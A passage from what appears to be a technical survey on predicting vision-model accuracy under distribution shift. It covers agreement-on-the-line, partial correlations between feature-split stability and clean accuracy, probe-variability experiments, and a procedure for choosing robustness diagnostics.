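Locating the line normally takes some labelled data from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) showed how to estimate it without those labels, by measuring the agreement between two networks, which is the share of inputs to which they give the same answer. For neural networks, when accuracy follows a line, agreement follows one with nearly the same slope and intercept.

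Suppose two networks agree on 95% of clean images and 87.4% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 90% and 78.3%. On the probit scale, agreement falls from 1.645 to 1.145 for the first pair and from 1.282 to 0.782 for the second, so the line through these points subtracts 0.5. For a network with 93% clean accuracy, subtracting 0.5 lowers the probit from 1.476 to 0.976, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 83.5% on the shifted images.

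The method outperformed earlier ways of predicting OOD accuracy from unlabelled data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* does not claim that the pattern is universal, but users can check whether agreement follows a line before relying on the method. Agreement alone is a poor guide to accuracy, because networks that share a shortcut can agree and all be wrong. The method also needs several networks and a sample of the new data, whereas most of the geometric measures discussed above need neither.

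Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy under distribution shift. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relationship between the two for some CIFAR-10 corruptions, especially Gaussian noise. The clearest exception was Camelyon17, in which a network looks for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital it has not seen. Networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Strong data augmentation reduced this variation. Averaging each type of network over ten training runs did not remove it, so the random seed was not its only cause.

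Higher clean accuracy can even go with lower OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that this negative correlation can arise when data are noisy and contain nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. They also proved a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier under such conditions. Intuitively, a network has to use irrelevant features to fit mislabelled examples, which may do little harm until those features shift. If the networks that fit the training data most closely are also the most accurate on familiar data, they can be the least accurate once the features shift.

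Clean accuracy is still a useful baseline despite these exceptions, since it beat the geometric markers on corrupted images in the experiments by Chou and colleagues.

A line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under shift can fit well across models ranging from poor to excellent and still not predict how the 50 copies of ResNet-50 differ, because their clean accuracy was almost the same. On a line with a slope of 1, their clean spread of 0.11 points would correspond to a spread of about 0.1 points on pixelated images, but the actual spread was 2.4 points. Geometry therefore has the most room to help among models with similar clean accuracy, or on shifts where clean accuracy is a poor predictor.

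### Separating stability from accuracy

Suppose that, across a set of models, stability correlates at 0.60 with OOD accuracy and at 0.65 with clean accuracy, while clean and OOD accuracy correlate at 0.90. The partial correlation between stability and OOD accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy, is

(0.60 − 0.65 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.65²)(1 − 0.90²)) = 0.015 / 0.331 ≈ 0.05

Clean accuracy alone explains 81% of the variance in OOD accuracy, and adding stability raises this to 81.04%. The correlation of 0.60 between stability and OOD accuracy is almost exactly what we would expect from a measure that tracks clean accuracy and contains no other information about OOD performance.

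The partial correlation of 0.05 is sensitive to the measured correlation of 0.65 between stability and clean accuracy. If the measured correlation were 0.55, the partial correlation would be 0.29, and at 0.75 the partial correlation would be −0.26. With 50 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.79 for the measured correlation and about −0.24 to 0.32 for the partial correlation. Fifty models are therefore too few to show whether stability adds anything useful once accuracy is known.

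When clean accuracy is measured with noise, controlling for it can leave a correlation between stability and OOD accuracy even if stability adds no information. Suppose stability is related to OOD accuracy only through true clean accuracy, which correlates at 0.70 with stability and at 0.95 with OOD accuracy. The true partial correlation is then 0, but if noise makes up a fifth of the variance in measured clean accuracy, the estimated partial correlation is 0.32. Measuring clean accuracy on a larger test set reduces this error.

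Another approach is to hold accuracy nearly constant. Raju trained ResNet-18 networks with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. He varied only the size of those changes, called the radius, and trained 15 networks at each of six radii, including zero.

| SAM radius | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Feature-split stability | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Feature-split stability |
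|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.91% | 0.806 | 76.96% | 0.805 |
| 0.01 | 95.07% | 0.831 | 77.11% | 0.805 |
| 0.02 | 95.29% | 0.851 | 77.32% | 0.805 |
| 0.05 | 95.46% | 0.872 | 77.48% | 0.806 |
| 0.10 | 95.56% | 0.872 | 77.82% | 0.814 |
| 0.20 | 95.50% | 0.851 | 78.05% | 0.822 |

On CIFAR-10, stability rose by 0.067 while accuracy changed by about half a point, and the rise occurred for all 15 seeds. Training can therefore change feature-split stability without much effect on accuracy. But the rank correlation between accuracy and stability across the six averages is still 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100. Six settings of one control are too few to support a general claim, and they give no reason to think that stability adds information beyond accuracy. Raju aimed to separate stability from CKA and did not report whether the more stable networks performed better on shifted data.

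### Probes on random halves

The best evidence that feature-split stability adds information beyond accuracy comes from the change it was designed for, the loss of random coordinates. For each combination of his 170 vision models and six datasets, Raju trained 100 linear probes. Each probe received a different random half of the coordinates, but all used the same train-test split. He then calculated the standard deviation of the 100 test accuracies, which is low when accuracy hardly depends on which coordinates the probe receives.

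If stability is useful here, it should correlate negatively with this variability. The table gives the Spearman correlations across models, first without controls and then controlling for LogME or for the probes' mean accuracy. The last column gives the correlation between LogME and variability, controlling for stability.

| Dataset | Stability, raw | Stability, given LogME | Stability, given mean accuracy | LogME, given stability |
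|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.294 | −0.318 | −0.458 | −0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.337 | −0.513 | −0.570 | −0.860 |
| DTD (textures) | −0.405 | −0.371 | −0.533 | −0.507 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.690 | −0.454 | −0.574 | −0.723 |
| Oxford Pets | −0.117 | −0.352 | −0.138 | −0.713 |
| Flowers-102 | +0.379 | +0.087 | −0.073 | −0.833 |

Controlling for LogME leaves a clear negative correlation between stability and rank on every dataset except Flowers-102. Raju treats this as the main analysis, but the column for mean accuracy is more relevant to someone who already knows how accurate the probes are. Controlling for mean accuracy leaves a clear correlation on four datasets, but not a significant one on Oxford Pets or Flowers-102. On those four datasets, stability accounts for 21% to 33% of the remaining variation in rank.

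Stability does add information beyond accuracy, but the evidence is weaker if we count only the 36 model families as independent. The correlation of −0.318 on CIFAR-10 would then have a 95% interval of roughly −0.59 to +0.02, which includes zero. The intervals for the correlations controlling for mean accuracy on the four datasets would still exclude zero.

LogME was the stronger predictor on every dataset. If every half of the coordinates contains enough information to separate the classes, as seems true of DINOv2, the probes will do well even if other distances differ between the halves.

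The raw correlation can have the wrong sign, as it does on Flowers-102. Among the third of models with the least accurate probes on this dataset, more stable models tended to have steadier probes (−0.34), but in the middle and top thirds they tended to have less steady ones (+0.33 and +0.35). A ceiling on accuracy may be partly responsible, because a probe that is almost always right has little room to vary. Raju's sampling may have made this worse. He drew 5,000 images for Flowers-102, with replacement where the dataset was smaller. If he split them into training and test sets afterwards, copies of the same photograph could have been in both sets and raised the accuracy of every probe.

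Raju repeated the analysis with 20 random halves instead of 100. The correlations kept the same signs, but several were weaker. For CIFAR-100, the correlation controlling for LogME was −0.342 instead of −0.513. This is expected because noise in the outcome weakens correlations, and a standard deviation estimated from 20 values has a typical error of about 16%, compared with 7% for 100 values.

The variation in accuracy is small. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of probe accuracy was 0.19 percentage points for the fourth-steadiest family and 0.48 for the 31st. On DTD, it was 0.68 for the steadiest family and 1.02 for the 33rd. This variation matters when comparing two models that differ by half a point, but any random half is adequate for most other purposes.

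The main advantage of feature-split stability over LogME is that it needs no labels. But without labels, an analyst cannot control for LogME or accuracy and has to rely on the raw relationship, which ranges from −0.690 to +0.379. An analyst with labels can train a few probes on random halves and measure their variability directly.

### Choosing and testing a measure

A diagnostic is useful when it informs a particular decision. For each common decision, the table lists the measures that suit it best and the simpler alternatives they have to outperform.

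| Decision | What changes | Suitable measure | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which network to use when an analysis will include only some coordinates | The coordinates | Feature-split stability, computed in the coordinates the analysis will use | LogME, or the spread of a few probes on random halves |
| Which retrained copy to deploy | The seed | Distance from a copy known to do well on shifted data | Accuracy on a small labelled sample of shifted data |
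| Whether a network will cope with blur or noise | The inputs | Displacement of the embeddings relative to the margin | Accuracy on labelled images after adding the blur or noise |
| Which frozen network to reuse for new categories | The task | Effective dimension or participation ratio within classes | LogME or a probe on a few labelled examples |
| Whether fine-tuning has damaged a network | The weights | RDM or CKA drift on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Accuracy before and after |

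The evidence so far suggests the following procedure.

1. Write down the decision, the perturbation and the outcome before computing any geometry. "Robustness" is too vague an outcome, while "accuracy on images from the new camera" is specific enough.
2. Check that the networks differ on that outcome by more than the noise in the test set. If they don't, use a larger test set, or accept that the choice between them hardly matters.
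3. Compute clean accuracy on the same networks, and agreement if there are unlabelled data from the new conditions. Add cheap statistics such as the length of the embeddings and, for checkpoints, the epoch number.
4. Report the partial correlation, controlling for clean accuracy, with a confidence interval. To calculate the interval, resample whole families or training runs instead of single models. Repeat the measurement with different inputs and seeds.
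5. Choose the measure, the layer, the settings and the expected sign on one group of networks, and test them on another. If we try 20 independent measures that have nothing to do with the outcome on 50 networks, the best will typically correlate with it at about 0.3 in one direction or the other. Trying one measure at 20 layers carries a similar risk, though a smaller one if the layers resemble one another.
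6. Convert the result into the units of the decision, such as the accuracy gained by choosing with the measure instead of without it.

The same correlation can produce very different gains in accuracy, depending on how much accuracy varies among the models. Suppose a measure correlates at 0.3 with accuracy on pixelated images among the 50 ResNets, where accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. The best of 50 values from a normal distribution is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the measure and the accuracy are both roughly normal, choosing the ResNet with the best score gains 0.3 × 2.25 × 2.4, or about 1.6 percentage points, over choosing at random. On clean images, where the standard deviation is only 0.11 points, the same correlation would gain 0.07 points.

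A gain of 1.6 points from clean data alone would be useful, but testing the copies directly on pixelated photographs would gain more. Anyone with 1,000 labelled photographs can pixelate them and test all 50 copies. Each copy's score would have a chance error of about 1.3 points, so the scores would correlate at about 0.89 with the copies' true accuracy, and choosing the copy with the best score would gain about 4.8 points. Geometry is more useful when nobody can simulate or sample the change beforehand, as with a camera that a hospital has yet to buy.
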